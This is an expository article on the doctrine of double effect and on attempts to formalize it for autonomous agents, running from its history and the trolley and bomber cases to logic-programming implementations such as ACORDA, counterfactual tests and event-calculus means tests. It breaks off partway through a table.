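# Formalizing the doctrine of double effect for autonomous agents

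## The doctrine and the cases used to test it

The doctrine of double effect is an ethical principle for judging actions that do both good and harm. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm, even a death, as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, but may not cause the same harm as a means to that end. Catholic theologians developed the principle over several centuries, and people have since applied it to bombing in war, surgery on pregnant women and pain relief for the dying. Since 2007, computer scientists have been trying to state it precisely enough for a program to apply. They hope to understand human moral judgement better by modelling it, and they expect autonomous software to face moral dilemmas, for instance in hospitals.

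### The four conditions

In 1949 the Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, stated the doctrine as four conditions. A person who foresees that an action will have a good effect and a bad one may go ahead if all four hold at once:

1. *Nature of the act.* The action, considered apart from its effects, is good or at least morally indifferent.
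2. *Right intention.* The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. *Means and end.* The bad effect does not produce the good effect.
4. *Proportionality.* The agent has a reason grave enough to justify letting the bad effect happen.

The labels are close to those in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015), which turns the conditions into a program. Its narrow reading of the first condition counts lying and stealing as wrong in themselves, but not pushing. Pushing a stranger off a bridge therefore passes that condition, and if the act is wrong, it must fail one of the others.

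Other versions of the list differ in ways that matter to a programmer. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, requires in its third condition that the good effect follow from the action at least as immediately as the bad effect in the order of causation, regardless of which happens first. Its second condition adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Mangan's list doesn't include this duty, so a program that follows his wording literally could approve a harmful act when a harmless alternative is available, unless the programmer reads the duty into the fourth condition.

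### From self-defence to a general principle

Mangan finds the first statement of the doctrine in Thomas Aquinas, who asked in the thirteenth century whether a man may kill an attacker. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, in this case the defender's survival and the attacker's death, and that the effect the agent intends determines the act's moral character. A private person may therefore defend himself even if he foresees that the attacker will die, but he may not intend to kill. He also may not use more violence than the defence requires, a limit that later developed into the proportionality condition.

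Whether Aquinas held the modern doctrine depends on what he meant by "intend". In a 1937 dissertation, Vicente Alonso argued that the word covered only the ultimate end of an action. On that reading, Aquinas allowed a defender to choose the attacker's death as a means, provided the defender did not want it for its own sake, and so did not hold the third condition. Mangan replied that Aquinas speaks elsewhere of intending intermediate ends, and that the same article allows a public officer to intend a killing for the sake of the common good, which is to intend it as a means. Mangan thought his reading was more reasonable but did not claim to have proved it. Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning*, agrees with those who think the principle changed character between Aquinas and the later manuals of moral theology.

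Early in the sixteenth century, Cardinal Cajetan wrote that an agent intends both ends and means, but not what merely follows. In his example, a doctor intends to bring about health by means of a potion but does not intend the weakness it also causes. In 1647 the Salmanticenses, a group of theologians at Salamanca, gave the principle a treatment general enough to apply across all of moral theology. Mangan warns that the doctrine is "not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula" and that moralists who apply it to identical cases frequently reach opposite conclusions, which matters for anyone who means to program it.

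Philippa Foot brought the doctrine into secular philosophy's debate about killing with *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which defines it in Bentham's terms. A person *directly* intends the ends he aims at and the means he uses to reach them, and *obliquely* intends whatever else he foresees. On Foot's definition, the doctrine sometimes lets a person cause obliquely a harm that he would not be allowed to intend directly, but it does not permit every such harm. Foot recalls merchants who knowingly sold poisonous cooking oil. They wanted only the money, and the deaths were no part of their plan, but someone who accepts the doctrine does not have to excuse them.

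Her best-known examples are a judge and a tram driver. Rioters will kill five hostages unless the judge has an innocent man executed for a crime. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. Each can trade one life for five, yet most people think that the driver should steer and are appalled at the thought of the judge framing a man. Foot observed that if the man on the track manages to cling to the tunnel wall, the driver does not jump down and finish him off with a crowbar. The judge needs his victim dead, and if the man proves hard to hang he must see to it that he dies some other way. (Foot herself ended by explaining the two cases through the difference between duties not to injure and duties to give aid.)

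### Two bombers

The standard example of the difference between intended and foreseen harm comes from war. A terror bomber drops bombs on civilians so that their deaths will break the enemy's will to fight. A strategic bomber (some writers call him the tactical bomber) attacks a military target, knowing that he will also kill civilians nearby. Even if both raids will kill the same number of people and both pilots are equally sure of it, the usual judgement is that the terror bomber acts wrongly and the strategic bomber may act rightly. According to Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, the philosopher Michael Bratman gave the pair its now popular form, drawing on earlier cases by Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett.

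If the pilots may share every belief about what will happen, the difference between them has to lie in their plans. Bratman proposed tests for what a person intends, and *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) summarises Frances Kamm's reading of them. Someone who intends a result looks for means to it, tries another way if the first fails, and drops other intentions that would conflict with it. Suppose that the civilians leave town the night before the raid. The terror bomber now has to find out where they went, while the strategic bomber flies the same mission as before.

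The bombers also help to show why the second and third conditions are separate. The second concerns what the agent intends, while the third, as Mangan words it, concerns whether the harm produces the good effect. An action can therefore meet one and fail the other, even if "intend" has Foot's strict sense, in which whoever uses a harm as a means intends it. That sense can make the third condition look like a repetition of the second. Mangan avoids the overlap by reading the second as a rule about the action's ultimate end, which leaves means to the third.

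In one case, a strategic bomber volunteers to raid a factory because he hates the people who live next to it. He violates the second condition because he wants them dead, but he satisfies the third because their deaths do not help destroy the factory, so the bad effect does not produce the good one. In another case, a strategic bomber with no such grudge believes that losing the factory will force the enemy to surrender. He does not know that the factory is empty, and the enemy surrenders out of horror at the civilian deaths. Here the harm produces the good, though he never intended the harm.

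A programmer has to decide how to interpret the third condition in the second pilot's case. He used the deaths as a means, without knowing it, if "means" refers to the actual chain of causes, but not if it refers to the chain as he pictured it. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) adopts the second reading, holding that an agent intends an effect if and only if it is his end or he believes that it belongs to the causal sequence leading to his end. A program can apply that definition only if it contains a record of what the agent believes.

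### Six trolley cases

Most of the formal work uses cases descended from Foot's tram. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya take six of them from research on human moral judgement. At the start of all six, the conductor of a trolley has fainted, and the trolley is running towards five people who cannot get up the steep banks of the track in time.

In *Bystander*, Hank stands next to a switch that will turn the trolley onto a parallel side track, where a man is standing with his back turned. If Hank throws the switch, the five live and the man dies. In *Footbridge*, Ian stands beside a heavy man on a bridge over the track and can shove him into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it. In *Drop Man*, Victor throws a switch that drops the heavy man from the bridge onto the track, instead of shoving him. In *Collapse Bridge*, Walter's switch brings down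 the footbridge. The wreckage stops the trolley, and a man who was standing on the bridge dies in the fall.

The other two cases have a side track that rejoins the main line, so turning the trolley only delays it. In *Loop Track*, a heavy man is standing on the side track. If Ned throws the switch, the trolley will hit the man and slow down, giving the five time to escape. In *Man-in-front*, a man is standing in front of a heavy object on the side track. If Oscar throws the switch, the trolley will kill the man and then hit the object, which will slow it down.

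| Case | What saves the five | Part the man plays in saving them | Verdict under double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The trolley leaves their track | None | Permissible |
| Footbridge | The man's body stops the trolley | Means | Impermissible |
| Loop Track | The man's body slows the trolley | Means | Impermissible |
| Man-in-front | A heavy object slows the trolley | None | Permissible |
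| Drop Man | The man's body stops the trolley | Means | Impermissible |
| Collapse Bridge | The fallen bridge stops the trolley | None | Permissible |

These verdicts match the majority answers that researchers have collected from the public, as Pereira and Saptawijaya report them. The cases are most useful when compared in pairs. Footbridge and Drop Man differ only in physical contact, and the verdict is the same. Drop Man and Collapse Bridge differ in whether a body or a thing stops the trolley, as do Loop Track and Man-in-front, and in both pairs the verdict differs. Man-in-front also shows why the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s qualification about time matters. The man dies before anyone is safe, so a program that treated whatever happens first as the means would get this case wrong.

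The set leaves a good deal of the doctrine alone. The numbers are always five against one, so the proportionality condition never decides a case, and no act on the list is wrong in itself in the narrow sense that Berreby and colleagues give to the phrase. Nor does anyone bear a grudge. The six cases are a test of the third condition, together with as much of the second as follows from it. (Berreby and colleagues use only two of them, Bystander and Footbridge, under the names "switch" and "push", and put both into a single scene in which the agent can do either.)

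### Loop Track and triple effect

Judith Jarvis Thomson devised the original version of Loop Track in 1985 as an objection to double effect. In her case, the trolley would run round the loop and kill the five from the other side if the man were not there to stop it, so the collision is causally necessary to saving them, as it is on the footbridge. Yet Thomson found it permissible to turn the trolley, because she thought a few extra yards of track could hardly make a moral difference. If she was right, the doctrine wrongly prohibits turning it.

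Kamm tried to save most of the doctrine by revising it in a 2000 paper and in her book *Intricate Ethics* (2007). Her *doctrine of triple effect* distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about a harm from acting *because* the harm will occur. It still rules out the first but can permit the second. In her example, you want to give a party to have fun, but you foresee a mess that you would not be willing to clean up alone. You also foresee that your guests will feel indebted and help. You give the party because they will feel indebted, in the sense that you would not give it otherwise, but not in order to make them feel that way.

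She then describes Loop Track as having the same structure. The five face one threat, the trolley coming from the front. Turning the trolley removes that threat but creates another, because the trolley would come round and hit them from behind if it did not hit the man on the loop and stop. On this account, the agent's goal is to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front, and the collision with the man only removes the second threat, which would have made reaching that goal pointless. The agent therefore turns the trolley because it will hit the man, not in order to hit him.

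Kamm supports this with Bratman's tests. The agent notices that what he must do anyway will cause the trolley to hit the man, but he does not look for ways to hit him. If the trolley were going to jump over the man, the agent would not be committed to giving it an extra push to make sure it hit him. He could also turn the trolley and then try to pull the man clear without contradicting himself. Pereira and Saptawijaya add a variant in which the loop is empty and the agent has to shove a man onto it. The shove's only purpose is to get the man hit, so triple effect forbids it, as double effect does.

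Liao objects to describing Ned's goal as preventing a collision *from the front*. A trolley from behind is just as lethal, so the natural description of the goal is that the trolley should not hit the five at all, and the man's body is then a means to that goal. Pruss (2022) similarly argues that keeping people from being hit from the front is a worthy aim only if they will also escape being hit from elsewhere. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, points out that turning the trolley lessens the danger to the five only because the man will stop it. He doubts that anyone can find a moral difference between the looping cases and the footbridge.

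Liao also thinks that Kamm's use of the tests requires too much for an effect to count as intended. In one example, your mortal enemy at a party asks you to pass a tray which, unknown to him, contains nuts that will kill him. You pass it, delighted. You did not search for a way to kill him and would not try another if he declined the nuts, but you plainly intended his death. The example does not depend on an odd layout of tracks, and it seriously weakens the first two of Kamm's supporting arguments. It does not undermine Kamm's own party example, where Liao grants that the distinction is easier to draw.

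Whether or not triple effect is right, it is useful to a programmer because its dispute with double effect is narrow. Pruss states the principle almost as a template: an act has an intended good effect and a foreseen evil one, and the evil leads to a further good that the agent does not intend but counts among his reasons. On Loop Track, the first good is the removal of the frontal threat, the evil is the collision, and the further good is that the trolley never arrives from behind. Someone who applies double effect accepts the same chain of causes but treats the saving of the five as one goal, and more facts about the trolley or the tracks would not settle which view is right.

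### What a program needs

A formalization replaces a story with statements from which a computer can derive a verdict. It needs the facts of the situation, such as who is standing where, and causal rules that specify what each action would bring about. It needs a *means test*, a procedure that classifies each bad effect as a means or a side effect. It also needs a scale for comparing good with bad and some source for the agent's intentions. The case of Hank's switch illustrates how these parts fit together.

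One family of programs describes the world through *fluents* and *events*. A fluent is a property that can change over time, such as "the man is alive" or "the points are set to the main track". An event is something that happens at a moment and starts or ends fluents. The *event calculus*, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a logic for working out which fluents hold at which times. In the version of Berreby and colleagues, its central rules say, in words:

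- if an event that starts a fluent occurs at time *T*, the fluent holds at *T* + 1;
- a fluent that holds at *T* still holds at *T* + 1, unless an event ends it.

Under the second rule, a fluent keeps its value from one moment to the next unless something changes it, except for a few fluents, such as the trolley's position, that last for only one step. The formalization also distinguishes actions, which need an agent, from automatic events, which occur by themselves once their preconditions hold.

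In a simplified run of Bystander, the trolley is at the start of the main track at time 0 and all six people are alive. Hank throws the switch, which ends the fluent "the points are set to the main track". Automatic events then move the trolley down the side track, section by section. When the trolley and the man are on the same section, a crash occurs and ends "the man is alive". No event ends "the five are alive", so by the second rule that fluent still holds at the end of the run. If Hank does nothing, then under the same rules the trolley goes down the main track and "the five are alive" ends instead.

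The other family uses *structural equations*. Here each feature of the situation is a variable, and an equation says how its value depends on other variables. Let $S=1$ if the agent throws the switch, $H=1$ if the trolley hits the man, $D=1$ if the man dies and $F=1$ if the five die, with 0 for "no" in each case. Then Bystander is

$$H=S,\qquad D=H,\qquad F=1-S,$$

and Loop Track is

$$H=S,\qquad D=H,\qquad F=1-H.$$

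In both sets of equations, if we throw the switch, the trolley hits the man, he dies and the five live. To tell the cases apart we need an *intervention*, which means deleting one variable's equation, fixing that variable at a chosen value and recomputing the others. If we keep $S=1$ but fix $H=0$, as if the man had leapt clear at the last second, $F$ stays at 0 in Bystander and the five still live, but in Loop Track $F$ becomes 1 and they die. So once the trolley is on the loop, the five would not survive without the collision, which makes it a *but-for cause* of their survival. The collision in Bystander is not one, so this comparison already works as a simple means test.

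It also shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of variables. If we fix $D=0$ in Loop Track and leave the collision unchanged, the trolley hits the man but he somehow lives, and the five still survive. The man's death is therefore a side effect when the test is applied to $D$, so Ned may throw the switch, but he may not when it is applied to $H$. This is an example of the closeness problem, which arises because one can always say that the agent needed only something just short of the harm.

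For trolley cases, the scale can be as simple as a head count. Berreby and colleagues record the number of people in each group, and under their proportionality condition the good effect must be at least equivalent to the bad one.

Intentions are harder to supply, because neither the fluents nor the equations contain any. Hank's run of events is the same whether he pities the man on the side track or has wanted to kill him for years. A programmer can treat whatever lies on the causal path to the goal as intended, but someone must still specify the goal. If Ned's goal is that the trolley does not hit the five, the collision on Loop Track is a means to it. Under Kamm's narrower goal, that the trolley does not hit them from the front, the collision is no longer on the causal path, though the equations are unchanged.

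## Ruling out outcomes labelled as intentional killing: prospective logic programming

In 2007, Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote programs that apply double effect by filtering possible outcomes. The agent lists its available actions and works out the outcome of each. It discards any outcome that involves killing someone intentionally, then chooses the best of the rest. A longer version of their paper, published in 2009, includes code for all six trolley cases and a rule for triple effect.

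The programs run on ACORDA. In *Prospective Logic Programming with ACORDA*, Lopes and Pereira wanted a program that could look ahead to its possible futures and prefer some to others, a style of programming they call *prospective*. ACORDA's original purpose had nothing to do with ethics.

### Looking ahead

A logic program is a list of facts and if-then rules. A prospective program also has *abducibles*, which are hypotheses that no rule establishes but that the agent may adopt to see what would follow. An abducible can be a guess about the world or an action the agent might take. In *Prospective Logic Agents*, Pereira and Lopes give the example of an agent that receives a tornado forecast. Boarding up the house becomes an option only once the forecast has made a tornado worth considering. If the agent decides to board up the house but has no boards, it must buy some.

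ACORDA combines the available hypotheses and computes what follows from each combination. Each result is a *stable model*, or answer set. A set of statements is a stable model if applying the rules, with everything outside the set assumed false, yields exactly that set. In the trolley programs, each stable model describes one possible future, with the agent's actions and their consequences.

Two kinds of filter then reduce the number of futures. An *integrity constraint* deletes every model in which some forbidden combination of statements is true. A *preference* compares the remaining models by their consequences, for example with a numerical score. Pereira and Lopes thought that agents with serious responsibilities might also need precepts that they must obey regardless of the scores. They referred readers to the work with Saptawijaya for these.

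### The code for Bystander and Footbridge

In ACORDA's notation, `<-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a full stop ends a rule. A line without an arrow is a fact. Names in lower case stand for particular things, properties and actions, while capital letters such as `X` and `N` are variables. Putting `not` before a statement means that the program cannot derive it. The 2009 program for Bystander, which gives the man on the side track the name John, contains these lines:

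| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `side_track.` | There is a side track. |
| `on_side(john).` `human(john).` | John is on it, and he is human. |
| `expect(watching).` | Watching is an option. |
| `train_straight <- consider(watching).` | If Hank watches, the trolley goes straight on. |
| `end(die(5)) <- train_straight.` | In that case the story ends with five deaths. |
| `expect(throwing_switch) <- side_track.` | Throwing the switch is an option if there is a side track. |
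| `turn_side <- consider(throwing_switch).` | If Hank throws the switch, the trolley turns. |
| `kill(1) <- human(X), on_side(X), turn_side.` | If the trolley turns and a human is on the side track, one person dies. |
| `end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- turn_side, kill(N).` | If the trolley turns and *N* people die, the story ends with the five saved and *N* people killed unintentionally. |
| `observed_end <- end(X).` `observed_end <- end(X,Y).` | Both kinds of ending count as endings. |
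| `exclusive(throwing_switch,decide).` `exclusive(watching,decide).` | Hank cannot do both. |

An action that the program expects is one that the agent can consider, unless another rule gives a reason against it. The label `ni_kill` marks a killing as not intentional. Its counterpart `i_kill`, which marks a killing as intentional, first appears in Footbridge. There John is standing near Ian (`stand_near(john)`) and is heavy (`heavy(john)`). Watching works as before, and the new rules are about shoving:

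| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `expect(shove(X)) <- stand_near(X).` | Ian can shove whatever is standing near him. |
| `on_track(X) <- consider(shove(X)).` | Whatever he shoves lands on the track. |
| `stop_train(X) <- on_track(X), heavy(X).` | Anything heavy on the track stops the trolley. |
| `kill(1) <- human(X), on_track(X).` | If a human is on the track, one person dies. |
| `kill(0) <- inanimate_object(X), on_track(X).` | If an object is on the track, nobody dies. |
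| `end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- inanimate_object(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).` | If an object stops the trolley, any killing is unintentional. |
| `end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).` | If a human stops the trolley, the killing is intentional. |

The means test then takes only three more rules:

- `falsum <- not observed_end.`
- `falsum <- intentional_killing.`
- `intentional_killing <- end(save_men,i_kill(Y)).`

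Here `falsum` stands for falsehood, and ACORDA deletes any model that would make it true. The first rule therefore removes futures that have no ending for the agent to evaluate. The other two remove every future in which an intentional killing saves the five.

Suppose Ian shoves John. John is heavy, so he stops the trolley, and he is human, so one person dies. The outcome is `end(save_men,i_kill(1))`, where `i_kill` marks an intentional killing. A constraint rules out such outcomes, so ACORDA discards this one, and Ian's remaining option is to watch. Hank's throwing the switch leads to `end(save_men,ni_kill(1))`, which the constraint doesn't rule out. A preference rule that counts deaths then ranks throwing the switch above watching.

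### Results on the six cases

Pereira and Saptawijaya added rocks to some of the cases to see whether the rules would still give sensible answers when the agent could use an object instead of a man. Under double effect, ACORDA gave these results:

| Case | Options left after the constraints | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Throw the switch, or watch | Throw the switch |
| Footbridge, with John and a rock beside Ian | Shove the rock, or watch | Shove the rock |
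| Footbridge, with either John or a rock | Watch in either situation, or shove the rock if it is there | Watch if it is John, shove if it is the rock |
| Loop Track, with John on the left loop and a rock on the right | Turn the trolley right, or watch | Turn it right |
| Loop Track, with either John or a rock on one loop | Watch in either situation, or throw the switch if the rock is there | Watch if it is John, throw the switch if it is the rock |
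| Man-in-front | Throw the switch, or watch | Throw the switch |
| Drop Man | Watch | Watch |
| Collapse Bridge | Throw the switch, or watch | Throw the switch |

The choices agree with the majority verdicts on all six cases. In Man-in-front, the rock slows the trolley, so the ending gets the label `ni_kill` even though the man dies first.

The "either John or a rock" versions use a neat trick. One rule puts John beside Ian if the program can't derive that the rock is there, and a second rule does the reverse. Each situation is stable on its own, so ACORDA produces models of both from a single program. (The printed code for the corresponding Loop Track version has `save(5)` in its endings where the constraint has `save_men`, so the constraint would not match them. Since ACORDA did remove the forbidden option, this is probably a misprint.)

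### A man on the loop and a man shoved onto it

To model triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya put Loop Track and their empty-loop variant into a single program. On the empty loop, Ned can throw the switch and do nothing else, in which case the five die, or he can throw it and also push a heavy man onto the track.

The five can now survive in two ways. The ending `standing_hitting` means that the trolley hit a man who was already standing on the loop, and `placing_hitting` means that it hit a man whom Ned put there. To apply triple effect, the programmer replaces the definition of intentional killing with this one:

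`intentional_killing <- end(save_men,placing_hitting).`

ACORDA now rules out the outcome in which Ned pushes a man onto the loop, but keeps the one in which he diverts the trolley towards a man already there. It finally selects throwing the switch if a man is already on the loop, and doing nothing if the loop is empty.

Pereira and Saptawijaya explain the difference with a feature called *inspection*, which checks whether something is true in a future without letting the agent take further actions to make it true. In Pereira and Lopes's illustration, an agent that has decided on tea may also consider scones, but it must not choose tea because it is considering scones. Once Ned has thrown the switch, inspection finds an obstacle on the occupied loop, but the empty loop will have one only if Ned also shoves someone.

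This test is easy to program but differs slightly from Kamm's, which is whether the agent acts in order to bring about the harm. The program checks whether the agent put the victim in position. The two tests give different results when the victims are already where the agent needs them. A terror bomber doesn't move civilians into the town, yet he bombs in order to kill them, which triple effect forbids. A program that modelled his case with the same two labels would permit the raid.

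### Does the programmer supply the answer?

Berreby and colleagues objected in 2015 that programs like these do not reason about intention, because the programmer has already specified which killings are intentional. They also objected that each case needs its own program, and that the programmer writes an action's effects into the rules instead of having the program infer them from an account of causes. They cited the Footbridge rule for `i_kill`, arguing that nothing in its conditions, `human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)`, indicates whether the killing is intentional, and that a programmer could have used the same conditions for either label.

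Their first criticism is correct about Bystander. The label `ni_kill` is written into the only rule that specifies an outcome for throwing the switch, so no change to the facts could make the program classify the killing as intentional.

This criticism is less fair to the other five double-effect programs, which share the pair of ending rules shown for Footbridge, with `slowdown_train` in place of `stop_train` for the two cases on side tracks. In these programs the label depends on whether a human or an object stops the trolley, which ACORDA derives from the facts. If we replace John with a rock, the label changalthough the rules stay the same. The conditions that Berreby and colleagues quote therefore contain a rudimentary means test, in which a killing is intentional if a human body stops the trolley.

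That test works only for a narrow range of stories. If Ian shoved a man too light to stop the trolley, and a passenger was so shocked by the man's death that she pulled the brake, the death would be a means to saving the five. But if we added this case to the Footbridge program, the killing would get the label `ni_kill`, because the trolley was stopped by a brake, which is an inanimate object. Terror bombing involves no trolley, so it would need new ending rules.

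The charge that each case needs its own program is also mostly right. Pereira and Saptawijaya model the cases separately, though they point out that some variants require new facts and few new rules. Sometimes even the preference has to change. In the version of Footbridge where either John or a rock is present, the rule that counts deaths would compare futures across the two situations. It would reject watching when John is there because shoving the rock kills nobody, even though there is no rock in that situation. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore replaced it with a rule that explicitly mentions the rock.

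To test the complaint about causes, we can delete the fact that John is on the side track in Bystander. Throwing the switch should now save five people without killing anyone. But the printed rules give that action an ending only if somebody dies, so the first constraint deletes this future, and Hank watches while five people die. *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, presents a more general program in which the programmer enters the number of people on the side track, and it gives the right answer when that number is zero. Even there, the five survive because the programmer wrote `save_men` into a rule, and the program does not derive that the trolley would otherwise have hit them.

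### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Pereira and Saptawijaya later dropped the two labels in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*. They don't mention Berreby and colleagues, but the change answers the first charge. They now test whether a harm is a means to a goal by using a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. When an action achieves a goal and also causes a harm, the program evaluates the sentence "if the harm had not occurred, the goal would not have been achieved". If the sentence is valid, the harm is a cause of the goal and the action is impermissible. Otherwise the harm is a side effect.

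This is the but-for test that structural equations allow, carried over into logic programming. The procedure follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals but leaves out the probabilities. The two bombers make a good example. With the names spelled out, the terror bomber's program has four rules:

- `war_ends <- enemy_terrorised.`
- `enemy_terrorised <- civilians_killed.`
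- `civilians_killed <- town_bombed.`
- `town_bombed <- terror_raid.`

The query is whether the war would have continued if the bomber had not killed the civilians. The program answers it in three steps.

1. *Abduction.* We start from what actually happened, which is that the civilians died and the war ended. The program looks for a hypothesis that explains both. The only one available is `terror_raid`, so the program adds it as a fact.
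2. *Action.* The program changes the rule about the deaths so that an intervention can block it. The rule becomes `civilians_killed <- town_bombed, not make_not(civilians_killed)`. It then adds `make_not(civilians_killed)` as a fact, which blocks the rule and leaves the others alone.
3. *Prediction.* The program works out the consequences again. The raid still takes place and the bombs still fall on the town, but nobody dies. The enemy is therefore not terrorised, and the war does not end.

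The counterfactual is valid, so the deaths are a means and the raid is impermissible. The strategic bomber's program has three rules:

- `war_ends <- target_bombed.`
- `target_bombed <- strategic_raid.`
- `civilians_killed <- strategic_raid.`

Here the first step yields `strategic_raid`, and the second step blocks the last rule. Even with that rule blocked, the bomber still hits the target and the war still ends, so the deaths are a side effect and the raid is permissible. No rule in either program contains the word "intentional".

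Pereira and Saptawijaya set out the logic in more detail in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*. They replace stable models with the *well-founded model*, in which a statement can be true, false or undefined. A program may have several stable models or none, but it has exactly one well-founded model, so the third step only has to check the answer in that model. They say they are only showing that counterfactuals can express both double and triple effect, not defending either.

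On Loop Track, the collision is again a but-for cause of the five's survival, so double effect forbids turning the trolley. Triple effect needs a further query, which is whether the trolley would have missed the man if nobody had pushed him. In the ordinary case nobody did push him, and the program has no hypothesis that could explain a push, so the counterfactual isn't valid and turning the trolley is permissible. If the agent has pushed the man onto an empty loop, blocking the push leaves the loop empty. The counterfactual is then valid, and both doctrines forbid the action. The further query replaces the labels `standing_hitting` and `placing_hitting`, but it still depends on who put the man on the track. (Pereira and Saptawijaya also report that 56% of respondents in a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues thought it permissible to turn the trolley on the loop. Their earlier papers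 had given the shared judgement as impermissible.)

*Modeling morality using logic programming* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2016) still uses ACORDA for trolley cases, alongside a second system for uncertain actions and a third, QUALM, for counterfactuals. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira call counterfactuals "a different approach" to permissibility, alongside constraints and preferences.

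Counterfactuals answer the objection about labels, since the same form of query works for both bombing and trolley cases. They help less with the other two objections, because the programmer still writes a separate set of causal rules for each case and chooses which goal and harm to query. In Loop Track, the harm is the collision, and the program contains no separate statement that the man dies, so a query can't test whether his death was necessary.

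The test can also misclassify a harm when a result has more than one sufficient cause. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe two allied countries that carry out a terror bombing together, where killings by either country are enough to terrorise the enemy. If we block only the first country's killings, the second country's killings still end the war, so the test classes the first country's as a side effect. The same happens if we block only the second country's. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this by treating the bombing as a joint action and blocking both sets of killings, which makes the counterfactual valid and the bombing impermissible. However, the programmer has to know in advance which harms to group together. Berreby and colleagues reject but-for definitions of cause because of cases like this, and look instead at the chain of events that actually took place.

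## Reading means and side effects off causal chains: event calculus and answer set programming

Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program has two layers. The lower layer describes trolleys, tracks and people without any moral vocabulary, and a solver uses it to compute which events happen and what they lead to. The upper layer contains the rights that events can violate and the conditions of double effect. To try a new scenario, a programmer edits only the lower layer and never has to label a killing as intentional.

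The separation matters for the doctrine's first condition. In this program, throwing the switch changes only where the trolley is, and pushing changes only where the man is. Neither action violates a right by itself, so both meet the condition. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) explain in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* that if a programmer takes a shortcut and makes a death the direct effect of pulling the lever, the action becomes bad in itself, as if the agent had shot the man.

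### Events, preconditions and effects

The programmer describes a story by listing what each event requires and what it changes. Four kinds of event are enough for the trolley story. The tracks consist of numbered sections, so `main(2)` is section 2 of the main track.

| Event | Kind | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `switch` | Action | The trolley is on `main(0)` | The trolley is on `side(0)` and not on `main(0)` |
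| `push` | Action | The man is on the bridge | The man is on the chosen section of track |
| `run` | Automatic | The trolley is on a section | The trolley is on the next section |
| `crash` | Automatic | The trolley and a group of people are on the same section | The group is not alive, and the trolley is no longer on that section |

If two automatic events are possible at once, only the one with priority occurs, and a crash has priority over a run. When the trolley reaches an occupied section, it therefore crashes instead of moving on, which is how a body comes to stop it. (A single event both kills the man and stops the trolley, and the verdicts depend on that choice.)

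### Causing and preventing

The program builds its causal chains from a relation called `Consequence`. A fluent is a consequence of an event if it is one of the event's effects, the event occurs, and the fluent holds one step later. An event is a consequence of a fluent if the fluent is one of its preconditions, the fluent holds, and the event occurs. The program then joins these links. For example, the man being on the track is a consequence of the push, and the crash is a consequence of him being there, so the crash is a consequence of the push.

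Berreby and colleagues chose `Consequence` over the but-for test because the but-for test gives the wrong answer in a standard puzzle about causes. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy is standing by with another rock and would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't. Since the bottle would have broken anyway, the but-for test does not count Suzy's throw as a cause, though she broke it. `Consequence` correctly counts her throw as a cause because it follows only the events that took place, and Billy never threw.

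A chain of actual events can't explain how someone is saved, though. On the footbridge, "the five are alive" is true from beginning to end, and no event makes it true. The crash with the pushed man saves them by stopping another crash from happening. For this the program has a second relation, `Prevents`. An event *E1* prevents an event *E2* if:

- (a) *E1* ends a fluent that is a precondition of *E2*, or of some event that would have led to *E2*;
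- (b) all the other preconditions of *E2* hold;
- (c) *E2* does not occur.

Throwing the switch takes the trolley off `main(0)`, where it had to be to reach the five at `main(4)`. The five are standing in place and the crash never occurs, so throwing the switch prevents it. Throwing the switch does not prevent a crash with the man on the bridge, even though the trolley would have passed beneath him, because he isn't on the track and so (b) fails.

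Berreby and colleagues intend (b) to guarantee that *E2* would have happened if *E1* had not. This is counterfactual dependence, which they had rejected as an account of causing but need for preventing. Their program checks it by following possible links in the list of preconditions and effects rather than by simulating events without *E1*, and this shortcut can fail. Suppose that a boulder on `main(3)` would have stopped the trolley before it reached the five. The switch still breaks a possible chain to the crash, and the five are still standing on `main(4)`, so the program derives that the switch prevents their deaths. It would count five lives saved against the life of the man on the side track, even though nobody on the main track was in danger.

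### The four rules

In the upper layer, a *right* is a fluent with moral importance, such as being alive. An event that ends a right is undesirable and an event that starts one is desirable. An action can do harm by causing an undesirable event or by preventing a desirable one, and it can do good in the two opposite ways. The means test therefore has four rules, each of which makes an action `A` impermissible when harm leads to good:

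| Harm, then good | Condition in the program | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bad event causes a good one | `Consequence(A,E1)`, `Consequence(E1,E2)` | Civilian deaths make the enemy surrender |
| A bad event prevents a bad one | `Consequence(A,E1)`, `Prevents(E1,E2)` | The crash with the pushed man keeps the trolley from the five |
| The loss of a good event prevents a bad one | `Prevents(A,E1)`, `Prevents(E1,E2)` | An army blocks a town's food convoy, and the hungry defenders cannot attack |
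| The loss of a good event causes a good one | `Prevents(A,E1)`, `Consequence(E1,E2)` | An army blocks the convoy, and the hungry defenders surrender |

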